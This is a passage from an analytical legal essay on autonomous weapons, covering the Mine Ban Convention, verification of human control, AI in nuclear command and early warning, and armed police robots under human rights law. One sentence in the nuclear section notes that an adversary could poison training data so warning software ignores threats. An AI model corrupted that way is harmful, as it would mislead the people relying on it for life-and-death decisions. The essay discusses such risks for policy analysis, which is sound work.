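The result changes if the army replaces the gun with a Claymore-type charge that goes off when image-recognition software detects a person. The charge is a munition, the army has placed it on a surface, and somebody's presence makes it explode. The definition does not require a simple trigger, so the trigger can be a neural network instead of a tripwire. A manufacturer would have a weak argument if it said that the software causes the explosion because it reacts only to people it classifies as enemies. The charge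 still explodes only when a person appears, and the convention does not require it to explode for everybody.

Amended Protocol II might cover the gun as a booby-trap, which it defines as any device that is meant to kill or injure and that "functions unexpectedly" when a person approaches an apparently harmless object or does something apparently safe. The definition does not mention explosions. A hidden gun that fires when someone opens a gate seems to fit, but a visible turret behind warning signs would not.

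A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Like a mine, it is an explosive munition, and some models could be programmed to attack people, but nobody places it anywhere. The word "placed" suits an object that stays where someone left it, even if a drone hovering at head height is arguably "near the ground". A drone designed to land on a roof or a verge, switch to standby and attack the next person to pass is much closer to a mine. The convention would probably ban it outright, including its production and storage.

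Weapons with two modes are harder to classify. If a factory sells a charge that can either wait for a soldier's command or fire by itself, the charge arguably meets the definition whichever mode is on, because the banned mode is part of its design. But the army might add the automatic mode later, by updating a charge designed only for command firing. Canada's Act implementing the convention, as published by Justice Canada, addresses this by covering a mine that is "designed, altered or intended" to be exploded by a person. To ban such a charge, a country whose law copies the convention word for word would have to argue that altering the weapon amounts to designing a new one.

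A human-control requirement would cover the tower gun and the circling drone because it would regulate people's decisions, regardless of whether the weapon sits on the ground or explodes. It could also apply to weapons aimed at vehicles, which the mine ban does not cover. It would add little to the rules on sensor-fired charges on the ground for the convention's parties, because the convention already bans them from having such charges under any degree of supervision. A new CCW protocol that allowed these charges within limits on time and area would not release those parties from the ban, since they can obey both treaties by not using the charges.

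### What a ban does that rules of conduct do not

IHL would judge each of the tower gun's attacks separately, and would also require many states to review the gun's legality before using it. A ban like the 1997 Mine Ban Convention would make it unlawful to have the gun at all, even in a warehouse in peacetime. Parties to the convention promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. They may keep only the minimum number needed to train people in clearing mines. They must punish violations by people under their jurisdiction.

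Human Rights Watch points to similar lists in the treaties on chemical weapons, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons as proof that states do not think banning the use of an unacceptable weapon is enough. It adds that the phrase "under any circumstances" matters for autonomous weapons because the police could use them too. A CCW protocol limited to armed conflict would have trouble covering police use.

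The convention also requires a state to destroy its stockpile within four years of joining and clear its mined areas within ten, though the other parties can extend the second deadline. Within 180 days, the state must report the number, types and, if possible, lot numbers of the mines it holds, the location of its minefields, and the status of its mine factories. It must update the report by 30 April each year.

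Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the annual Landmine Monitor, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks under these duties, more than 55 million mines in total, and that 157 of the 162 parties report having no stockpile. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign that publishes the Monitor, so it is not a neutral observer, but much of this information comes from governments' own declarations.

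If one party doubts another's declaration, it can send a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the other state has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the parties can vote by majority to send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts. The mission gives at least 72 hours' notice and may stay for up to 14 days, with no more than seven days at any one site. The host state must let the experts into places where they could expect to find relevant facts, but may make arrangements to protect sensitive equipment and information. Amended Protocol II has no such missions and relies on annual reports and consultations.

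### Checking whether people are in control

These methods suit mines because an expert can usually determine a mine's legal status by taking it apart, and an inspector can count mines in a depot and watch soldiers blow them up. Human control over an autonomous weapon depends largely on software and on what the crew do. The air-defence battery near the border has the same launcher, radar and missiles whether it is in automatic mode or in manual mode, when it waits for the crew's approval. An inspector who found it in manual mode one day could not tell which mode the crew would use the next. The Claymore already poses this problem on a small scale, but an inspector can at least see a tripwire.

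A treaty could require states to log who activated the weapon, what limits they set, what information they had on the screen and how long they looked at it before approving a shot. Investigators could then tell whether an officer had approved forty targets in ten minutes. But the state under suspicion would hold the log, and could edit it or refuse to release it by arguing that it reveals target profiles. A munition that explodes on its target also destroys any record it has not already transmitted. And the log would show that the officer pressed a button after fifteen seconds, but not whether the officer understood what was on the screen.

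In a test, a state could show foreign observers that a drone stays within its assigned area, obeys an order to abort and shuts down on time. But the results would apply only to the software version used that day. Observers would need some way to confirm that drones in the field run the same version, and armed forces have good reasons to update software often, for example when an enemy finds a way to fool it.

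Inspection on the model of the Mine Ban Convention would face two more obstacles. Seventy-two hours' notice gives the host state little time to hide a minefield but more than enough to install different software. The host's right to protect sensitive information would also probably cover the source code, which the experts would most want to read.

If a drone can recognise targets but has no radio link, nobody can call it off once it has flown out of sight. Inspectors could establish that by examining the drone. If they found a radio link, they would know only that a person could intervene. Inspection would therefore be better at enforcing a minimum, such as a working means of deactivation, than at showing that commanders exercised judgement.

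In Geneva in 2026, the United States and India suggested exchanges about national practice. These would serve as confidence-building, in which states voluntarily share information to reduce suspicion. Governments could start the exchanges without a treaty and without exposing any code, but they would choose what to share, so the exchanges would reveal little about a state that wanted to hide something. Investigations after incidents could reveal more, but the chair had cut the draft's paragraph on them to the essentials.

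Private monitors have done part of this work for mines. The Landmine Monitor found that companies and individuals in Ukraine were apparently making mines for drones to drop, partly from examples on social media, according to the Russian state news agency in TASS's *Kiev produces, uses prohibited mines in breach of its commitments* (2026). Mines leave wreckage and typical injuries, and sometimes someone photographs the fuse. A drone that chose its own target leaves much the same wreckage as one with a pilot, so outsiders would find it harder to detect violations of a human-control rule.

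### Five withdrawals and an attempted suspension

No party left the Mine Ban Convention for more than 25 years. Then Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew in 2025 and 2026, citing the growing threat from Russia. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026), an AFP report, calls these the treaty's first withdrawals. Poland's, the last, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

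The five had a clear legal right to leave. Under Article 20 a state may withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty" if it notifies the other parties, the Security Council and the UN Secretary-General and explains its reasons in full. The other parties cannot veto the withdrawal, which takes effect six months later, so Poland must have given notice by about 20 August 2025. But a state that is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end remains bound until the conflict is over.

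Ukraine could not have left the convention this way during its war with Russia. On 18 July 2025 it announced instead that it would "suspend the operation" of the convention while the conflict lasted, citing extensive use of mines by Russia, which is not a party. Human Rights Watch calls the suspension unlawful and says that Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used new anti-personnel mines, including types delivered by drone. According to Global Rift, Canada, the UN and legal experts also say that the treaty does not allow suspension. TASS, which has an interest in the matter, cites the Landmine Monitor in reporting that the parties reached the same conclusion at their 22nd meeting.

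The convention gives Ukraine very little legal basis for suspending it. It has no suspension clause, it forbids reservations, and the promise in Article 1 applies "under any circumstances". General treaty law lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but normally only if the parties did not foresee the change. The drafters of Article 20 plainly foresaw that a party might be at war and want to leave, and decided it should stay bound. Ukraine also cannot rely on a breach by Russia, because Russia never joined the treaty. Ukraine had itself broken the convention before the 2022 invasion. It missed a deadline of 1 June 2010 to destroy more than 3.3 million mines, according to the same TASS report. Human Rights Watch lists Ukraine and Greece as the two parties that still hold stockpiles in violation of Article 4.

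Some states have joined the treaty despite the withdrawals. Lebanon, which had held back since the early 2000s because of its security situation, joined in the middle of an armed conflict. According to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), it deposited its accession on 1 May 2026, and the treaty took effect for it on 1 November. The Marshall Islands and Tonga also joined. The 162 remaining parties include most of the world's states, although many of them face no enemy against whom they would want mines.

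The withdrawals show that a ban on a useful weapon is least secure where the weapon seems most useful. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) identified a similar difficulty for a binding duty of human control, since states are reluctant to give up the military value of autonomy while arms control in general is in poor shape. Article 20's exception for war did not prevent the withdrawals, because states that expected a war could leave before it began. Under a comparable rule in the CCW, a state that leaves must wait a year, and if it is then at war, it remains bound at least until the war ends. A protocol on autonomous weapons would inherit that rule, and a government worried about its neighbour would have the same reason to give notice early.

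The mine ban is harder to reverse quickly than a human-control rule would be, because a state that has destroyed its mines and closed its factories cannot replace them as soon as its withdrawal takes effect. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, starting in 2026, and that Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028. Finland will therefore have been outside the treaty for about two years before its own production starts. A state that left a human-control treaty would already own the launchers, drones and sensors, and might need only to change a setting. Negotiators could reduce that risk by also banning certain hardware, such as ground charges with built-in image recognition, but they could not do this for an air-defence battery without also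 taking away its manual mode.

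## Nuclear launch decisions and political promises of human control

Rival military powers have promised human control over one decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. They made the promise in speeches, policy papers and a summit statement. None has put it in a treaty, so unlike the parties to the mine ban, they have no treaty commitment to withdraw from.

Human control works differently for nuclear missiles than for the battery near the border. A ballistic missile flies to coordinates that planners chose long before, and nobody can call it back, so people control it through the order to launch and through the warnings and advice on which a leader bases that order. Armed forces call the equipment involved nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It includes the satellites and radars that detect an attack, the centres that assess their data, the software that prepares options and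 the links that carry orders to the crews.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

Britain, France and the United States have made the broadest promise. In *Explanation of vote* (2025), which France delivered at the UN on behalf of all three, they repeated their commitment to "maintain human control and involvement" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The formula dates from 2022, when the United States promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for such actions. The Trump administration joined the 2025 statement, so the American promise has survived at least one change of government.

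On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The preamble to UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes these words. This is the only one of the promises that two rivals made together. It covers only the decision itself, while the Western promise also covers actions that "inform" the decision, which must include at least some of the warning and analysis. A government that let software assess every warning unsupervised would break the Western promise but could claim to keep the American and Chinese one.

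India also took the narrower position. Its delegate Manish Tewari told the UN on 19 October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

The Assembly's preamble lists no comparable promise by Russia. Russian nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president but leaves open what software may do before he makes it. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case an enemy strike killed its leaders. According to former Soviet officers, a few officers in a bunker could launch the missiles once sensors established that nuclear explosions had occurred and that the leadership no longer answered. People would still have made the final decision, but they would have based it almost entirely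 on the sensor readings.

Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI after Presidents Trump and Xi met that month. One government could use such a channel to ask the other about a system that seemed to be malfunctioning, but the channel alone adds nothing to the 2024 promise.

### Twelve minutes to decide

Suppose a country keeps missiles in silos and plans to launch them before an incoming strike can destroy them. Its satellites detect the heat of five missiles rising from a rival's territory, about thirty minutes' flight away. Officers check that the satellites are working and reach the president in the eighth minute. The president must give any launch order by the twentieth minute so that the crews have time to receive, authenticate and carry it out. That leaves twelve minutes to decide, and ground radar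 cannot detect the missiles during the first four.

How much the president should trust the alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Say the warning system catches 99 of every 100 real attacks and raises a false alarm on one night in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary night is one in a million, false alarms are about ten times as common as true ones, and an alarm has only a 9% chance of being real. If the two countries are close to war and the chance of an attack that night is one in a thousand, the same alarm has a 99% chance of being real. The difference comes from a political judgement about how likely the rival is to attack, since the sensors' error rates are the same in both cases.

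Stanislav Petrov made this kind of judgement in September 1983 as the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre. Satellite data indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

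Suppose the president's country has installed AI that merges satellite data, radar tracks and intelligence reports into one estimate, and the screen shows an attack with 95% confidence. The software may already have raised its estimate because the rival is moving troops. If the president also knows about the troops and becomes more worried because of them, the president has counted the same fact twice. The software may also have learned to rate a missile attack as more likely during a crisis, and so treat an ambiguous radar echo as confirmation. The president would then believe that the satellite and radar data agreed, when the radar had shown very little.

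*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) describes several further problems. Developers have little data for training or testing such systems, so one that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An adversary could poison the training data to make the software ignore particular threats, and nobody might notice until a crisis. Operators under pressure may also rely too heavily on a model's recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's opinion. Even accurate software can shorten deliberation because it works so quickly. If it offers a ranked list of responses in the third minute, advisers may feel they should have an answer by the fifth.

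In all of these cases, the president sees the estimate, chooses an option and gives the order. A human still decides, which satisfies the promise Biden and Xi made. The Western promise should require more, since the estimate clearly informs the decision. But the governments that made it have not said publicly what "involvement" requires, so an officer who forwards the estimate without being able to question it might count as involved.

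AI could also strengthen the president's control. Software that recognised sunlight on clouds would have spared Petrov his decision, and software that ruled out a false alarm by the fifth minute would leave the president more time for the rest of the decision. How much work these systems take over from people matters less than whether officers can still see the satellite and radar evidence separately, and whether anyone with access to the president has the time and standing to disagree with the software.

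How long a leader has to decide whether to launch depends mostly on how the country has arranged its forces. If enough of its missiles are on submarines that would survive a first strike, the leader can wait to see whether anything lands, because waiting would not disarm the country and launching early would not save its cities. If the country relies on vulnerable silos, its leader has twelve minutes, whatever software it uses. Keeping missiles off high alert may therefore protect human control as much as any rule about AI.

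### The General Assembly resolution

Mexico presented the draft of resolution 80/23 on 30 October 2025, after consultations that had begun in July, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The Assembly adopted it on 1 December. Its first operative paragraph "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. The resolution then urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain voluntarily how they carry out those policies.

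The demand is wider than any of the governments' own promises because it covers the systems as a whole, including warning satellites. But Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* pointed out, in an otherwise supportive assessment, that the Assembly did not ask states to keep AI out of NC3. The Assembly also left "control" and "oversight" undefined.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour.

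Their reasons differed. Mennesson and Harjani report that Russia thought the discussion premature because the nuclear-weapon states had not yet held it among themselves. Pakistan objected that the resolution covered only NC3, not the other risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and ignored differences in how states run these systems and what they disclose about them. Britain, France and the United States said that it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They had a point, since the resolution mentions benefits only for verifying nuclear disarmament and making it transparent, not for reducing false alarms. But they restated their commitment to human control in the same statement, so they objected to the text rather than the principle. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations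 about their conduct.

The United States supported a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against the new version in 2025 because it feared "a global governance regime", according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025).

### The 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states and commits its other parties not to acquire nuclear weapons. The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to adopt a final document by consensus.

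At the conference in New York in April and May 2026, the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea supported human control over NC3, according to *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026). The second revision of the draft called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control". Russia objected that the reference was unnecessary. The conference's president circulated a third revision on 21 May. Its only remaining related words were "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies", according to *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026). It also dropped a call for the lowest feasible levels of alert and asked the nuclear-weapon states only to "explore voluntary measures" to reduce risks.

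The conference ended on 22 May without a final document, the third in a row to do so. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) identifies a paragraph about Iran as a major reason. The president told reporters that he had seen no consensus and so had not put the text to a decision. The draft had already dropped human control, so the final document would have omitted it even if the conference had succeeded.

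Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use as a bargaining chip. That may be true of Russia, but the evidence about the others is weaker. According to InDepthNews (2026), only Russia had opposed the passage on AI in earlier drafts, and its objection alone could have blocked consensus. The three Western nuclear states had voted against the Assembly's resolution, but they had no obvious reason to block a reference to their own policy.

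### Whether the promises bind anyone

The Assembly's resolution is not binding just because it uses the word "demands", but a government's own promise can sometimes bind it. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. In 1974 the French president and his ministers publicly announced that France would finish that summer's tests and then test only underground. In the *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December 1974, the Court held that these statements bound France and that there was nothing left to decide.

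Under those judgments, a public statement creates a legal obligation if the state intends it to, even if no other state accepts it or offers anything in return. The judges infer the intention from the wording and the circumstances, and they interpret narrowly any statement by which a state limits its own freedom of action. In 1995, for example, when France resumed testing underground, the Court refused New Zealand's request to reopen the case because the 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests.

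The statement by Biden and Xi is unlikely to pass this test. They "affirmed the need" for human control, which describes a shared opinion more than an undertaking, and they could have signed an agreement if they had wanted one. The Court reasoned similarly in 1986 in a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali. Mali's president had told a journalist that he would accept a commission's decision even if it drew the frontier through his capital. The Court found that he had not bound Mali, since nothing had prevented the two countries from making a formal agreement.

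The Western promise has a stronger claim to be legally binding. Three governments have made it publicly to the whole world, repeated it over several years and called it a commitment. But they most recently repeated it while explaining why they had voted against a demand for human control, and words such as "critical" and "involvement" leave them a lot of room for interpretation. A court would probably treat the promise as political, in which case a government could abandon it with some diplomatic damage. If the promise is binding, a government could not revoke it arbitrarily, and other states could demand that it comply. A treaty would also let other states demand compliance, and it could define the duty and set out how a state may leave.

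A 1971 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union already comes close. It requires each side to maintain and improve, as it "deems necessary", its arrangements against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The two sides must also notify each other immediately if their warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, where this could create a risk of nuclear war. The treaty has no expiry date. It would surely treat a launch that software ordered without the president as unauthorised, but a launch that the president ordered on a false estimate would be harder to bring under it, since the president would have authorised the launch and each side judges its own precautions.

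### What the NPT and the nuclear ban treaty require

Article VI of the NPT obliges the parties to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on general disarmament "under strict and effective international control". "Control" there means international supervision of disarmament. Whether a state meets this obligation does not depend on whether people or software assess its warnings of attack. The article does not require human control, though states could include it in Article VI negotiations if they regard automated command systems as part of the arms race.

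Article I is closer in wording, because it forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". A state that let its own software launch missiles would not have transferred control to a recipient in the ordinary sense, since it would still own and run the system. The article might apply if a government gave a private contractor real power over launches.

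The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans its parties from having or using nuclear weapons, so they have no launch decision to control. A nuclear-armed state that joined would have to take its weapons off operational status immediately, but none has. On 4 December 2026, the treaty's 75 parties called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control over their weapons, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine stayed away from the meeting, and a treaty cannot bind states that have not joined it. Britain, France and the United States also reject any argument that the ban contributes to customary law.

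### What ended with New START

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also provided for inspections, regular data exchanges and a commission in which the two sides could raise problems. Inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Sethi and Samudra note that the two countries' strategic arsenals now have no binding limits for the first time in over fifty years.

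The treaty contained no rule on human control or AI, so its expiry did not end any duty to keep people in charge of a launch. But the expiry removed information that helps people interpret a warning. When each side knows roughly how many missiles the other has deployed and where, an officer can more easily tell a plausible attack from a faulty signal. Without limits, each side may also fear a strike large enough to destroy its silos, which would increase the pressure to launch on warning.

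The two countries still have a 1988 agreement to notify each other at least 24 hours before test-launching a long-range ballistic missile. When the president has twelve minutes to act, that notice could do more to prevent a mistaken launch than a promise that a human will decide.

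## Armed police robots and the right to life

The nuclear powers have at least said that people will decide whether to use their most destructive weapons, but few governments have made a similar promise about the weapons their police use in peacetime. In one of the rare public votes on the subject, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors approved an equipment policy on 29 November 2022, by 8 votes to 3, that let officers use robots for potentially lethal force, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots 22-172* (2022). The police chief called this a last resort. His department did not plan to put guns on its robots but wanted to be able to attach explosives in extraordinary circumstances, according to an NPR report copied on RallyPoint (2022). In 2016, Dallas police used explosives on a bomb-disposal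 robot to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead and was holding out in a college building.

A week later, after protests, the supervisors voted to ban the practice for now. They sent the question back to a committee and could still allow it in limited cases, according to OPB's *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022).

San Francisco's robots were remote-controlled, and an officer would have watched the suspect through a camera and set off the explosive charge. The policy would therefore have satisfied almost any human-control requirement. Human rights law restricts such killings whether or not a person controls the robot. Some lawyers argue that this law also forbids states from letting a machine choose whom to kill.

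No police force is confirmed to have let a robot fire at people by itself, but some governments have come close at borders and checkpoints. In the 1970s East Germany fitted its border fence with devices called SM-70s, which fired steel fragments along the fence when a fugitive disturbed a wire. South Korea has tested sentry guns that can detect intruders from the North on their own, though the manufacturer said they could not fire on their own. In 2022 the Israeli army installed a remote-controlled device at a checkpoint in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank, that could fire stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets and used software to track targets. Since 2025 Haitian security forces have attacked gangs in Port-au-Prince with explosive drones, killing hundreds of people, including children. As far as is publicly known, people pilot those drones.

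A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would not cover the use of force outside armed conflict. The experts' new mandate for 2027 and 2028 centres on how to apply international humanitarian law, according to Anews. Rules for police robots therefore have to come from human rights law.

### When police may kill

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary killing. The Covenant applies to all parts of federal states, so it covers San Francisco's police. But when the United States ratified the treaty in 1992, it declared that people could not rely on these rights directly in American courts.

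The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of eighteen independent experts, monitors the Covenant. It set out its interpretation of Article 6 in 2018 in *General comment No. 36*. General comments do not bind states, but courts often rely on them. According to the Committee, a killing that national law permits can still be arbitrary if it is unjust, unpredictable, unreasonable, unnecessary or disproportionate. Police may use potentially lethal force only when it is strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. They may not shoot an escaping prisoner who poses no such threat.

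The UN's Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, which a UN crime congress adopted in 1990, give more detail. Officers should try non-violent means first, as far as possible. They may use firearms against people only when there is a grave danger to life or a danger of serious injury, and less extreme means are insufficient. They may shoot to kill only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". They must normally identify themselves and give a warning, with enough time for the person to respond. Afterwards they must get medical help to anyone they have wounded and report the incident. These principles are not binding either, but the Committee expects all police operations to comply with them.

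Suppose an armed robot patrols a railway station, and a man runs towards a crowd with a knife. The police may shoot him only if he is about to kill or seriously injure someone. He might be a shopkeeper chasing the real attacker. If he is the attacker, a warning, a locked door or a Taser might stop him, and a shot that misses might hit a bystander. If he drops the knife a second before the robot fires, shooting him is no longer lawful.

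A soldier in battle needs to know much less about a target than a police officer does. He may normally shoot an enemy combatant who is asleep, running away or unaware of any danger, unless the combatant has surrendered or is out of action. The soldier mainly needs to know who the person is, while a police officer needs to know what the person is about to do and whether anything short of shooting would prevent it. Proportionality differs too, because an attacking force weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage and leaves enemy soldiers out of the calculation, while a police officer must count the harm to the suspect.

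This is why the kind of control that many delegations in Geneva preferred would not be enough for policing. Before an attack, a commander can limit a weapon to tanks within a certain valley for two hours, and every tank there may be a lawful target. A police chief cannot set a similar limit, because there is no class of people whom the police may shoot on sight in peacetime. Whoever switches on the station robot in the morning cannot know whether a man who arrives in the afternoon will pose an imminent threat, so a person or a machine has to judge that at the time.

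The rules would also have made San Francisco's policy hard to use lawfully, even with an officer at the controls. Police often shoot to protect themselves, but an officer steering a robot from a van may be in no danger. A robot that can carry a bomb to a suspect can often carry a camera, a telephone or tear gas instead. The Committee also says that people who kill in self-defence must direct the force carefully at the attacker alone, which is harder with explosives than with a bullet. The police could rarely meet these conditions, though perhaps they could if a gunman were killing hostages and no officer could reach him.

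The Committee wants states to have less-lethal weapons such as Tasers independently tested and to let only trained law enforcement officials use them. Read literally, this rules out a robot that fires a Taser by itself, since a robot is not a trained official. But the Committee probably meant only to keep such weapons away from untrained people, and it did not discuss robots in that passage.

### Planning and mistakes: the Gibraltar shootings

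On 6 March 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army. The authorities believed the three had parked a car bomb and could set it off by pressing a hidden button. They had no weapons or detonators on them, and there was no bomb in the car. Their families took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty from the Covenant. Under Article 2 of that convention, officials may use lethal force only when it is "absolutely necessary".

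In *McCann and Others v United Kingdom* (1995) the Court accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot, and it did not find that their actions in themselves violated the right to life. But by 10 votes to 9 it held that Britain had violated that right through the way officials planned and controlled the operation. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have stopped them at the border. They had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong, and had passed assumptions to the soldiers as if they were facts. The soldiers had also been ready to keep firing until the suspects were dead, with less caution than the Court expected from people enforcing the law.

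The judgment bears on how much control a person has when software identifies the threat. If an officer's screen labels a man "armed" without showing how uncertain the label is, the officer is in much the same position as the soldiers in Gibraltar. The officer may act reasonably and the state may still be responsible for the death. Judges could ask how the police tested the software, whether they told officers how often it was wrong, and whether the plan left any chance of an arrest. A state could not defend itself just by showing that an officer approved the shot.

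A killing is harder for the state to defend if no officer approved the shot. Under *McCann*, some mistakes are excused because the person who fired had an honest and well-founded belief about the danger. A robot has no honest belief to examine, so a court would have to look at the beliefs of the people who deployed it. They would know only something general, such as that the system had classified 98% of test cases correctly, and would have had no belief about the particular person it shot. A court might therefore refuse to excuse any mistaken killing by an autonomous robot. Alternatively, it might treat good test results as equivalent to a well-founded belief, but that would mean accepting in advance that the police will shoot some innocent people. The *McCann* judges criticised officials for not allowing for error, so they would have been unlikely to accept that.

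### Does the right to life already require a person to decide?

No human rights treaty mentions autonomous weapons. The most direct statement about them in human rights law is paragraph 65 of General Comment 36, where the UN Human Rights Committee says that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions, including about responsibility. The Committee concludes that states should not develop and use such weapons, in war or peace, unless "it has been established" that their use complies with Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and other international law.

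The Committee thus placed the burden of proof on the state but did not rule out that a state could meet it. It was stricter about protests in General Comment 37, adopted in 2020. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard's human rights clinic, quotes the comment's conclusion that fully autonomous lethal weapons "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". This is the closest UN human rights practice comes to a ban, but it covers only the policing of assemblies, and the comment does not bind states.

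The European Court has also dealt with weapons that fired by themselves. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v Germany* (2001), it upheld the convictions of three senior East German officials over deaths at the border. It said the mines and automatic-fire systems there had an "automatic and indiscriminate effect" and found that East Germany's border policy had violated its international human rights obligations, including under the Covenant. But the policy also included orders to stop fugitives at all costs, and the fugitives threatened nobody, so shooting them would have been unlawful even if a guard had decided to fire each time. The case therefore doesn't show how the Court would rule on a machine that fired only at people who were about to kill.

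Human Rights Watch argues that no machine could reliably make that distinction. To judge necessity, an officer reads tone of voice, facial expression and context. To judge proportionality, the officer considers the suspect's state of mind and demands. Because force must be a last resort, the officer first tries to persuade or negotiate. The organisation doubts that machines will ever do these things as well as people. It adds that a frightened person might not know how to behave in front of a robot, which could then mistake the fear for a threat.

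Parts of this argument depend on the state of the technology. Conversational AI can already issue a warning in dozens of languages and respond to the answer, which weakens the claim that a robot can't talk to a suspect. The argument also compares robots with officers at their best. A robot would not shoot out of fear, as officers sometimes do, and could let a suspect fire first because it has no life to protect. These points suggest that a state might one day establish compliance, but paragraph 65 requires it to do so before deployment. Accurately identifying weapons in pictures in a laboratory would not establish that a system could tell when shooting a particular person had become unavoidable. For now, the capability argument supports something close to a ban on autonomous lethal force in policing, though the ban could lapse as machines improve.

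The argument from dignity does not depend on how well machines perform. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made it in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that called on states to suspend the development of autonomous weapons. In a passage that Human Rights Watch quotes, he wrote that a person has to decide to use lethal force and take on the moral cost of each death. He wrote that machines should not have power over life and death because they have neither morality nor mortality. In later articles he derived the argument from the right to life itself, which he read as a right to a dignified life. On this reading, a person whom a machine is about to kill becomes an object to destroy and cannot appeal to the attacker's humanity.

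Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) report an objection to this view in *Programmed to Obey*. If programmers and commanders have set a weapon to attack only lawful targets, it is unclear how their decision differs morally from that of a soldier who fires. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, has argued that anyone who values compassion in soldiers must also count the times they kill civilians deliberately. A person whom a pilot bombs from ten kilometres up also has no chance to appeal to anyone, yet few lawyers think that this alone makes the bombing unlawful. A defender of Heyns could answer that the pilot or a commander at least chose that target, but the argument would then rest on the lack of a choice about a particular person, rather than on the victim's inability to plead for mercy.

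Shany and Shereshevsky base their own argument on choice. They start from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, in which Orwell did not shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, although the laws of war would have allowed it. IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to, so there is always a chance that a soldier will refrain, whether from compassion or on a whim. An autonomous weapon would apply force to the full extent the law allowed. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that this would remove something essential to human dignity, both for the person who might have refrained and for the person who might have hoped to be spared.

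They admit that IHL has no explicit rule to this effect, and find more support in human rights law. They point out that the Committee accepted Heyns's idea of a right to "a life with dignity" in General Comment 36 and linked dignity to personal autonomy. Since IHL doesn't address the dignity of people facing autonomous weapons, they suggest that human rights law could be the more specific law on this point, even in war. This support is not fully independent, because Heyns sat on the Committee when it adopted the comment and Shany was its rapporteur for the text. The comment shows that other experts on the Committee accepted their approach, but states are not obliged to do so.

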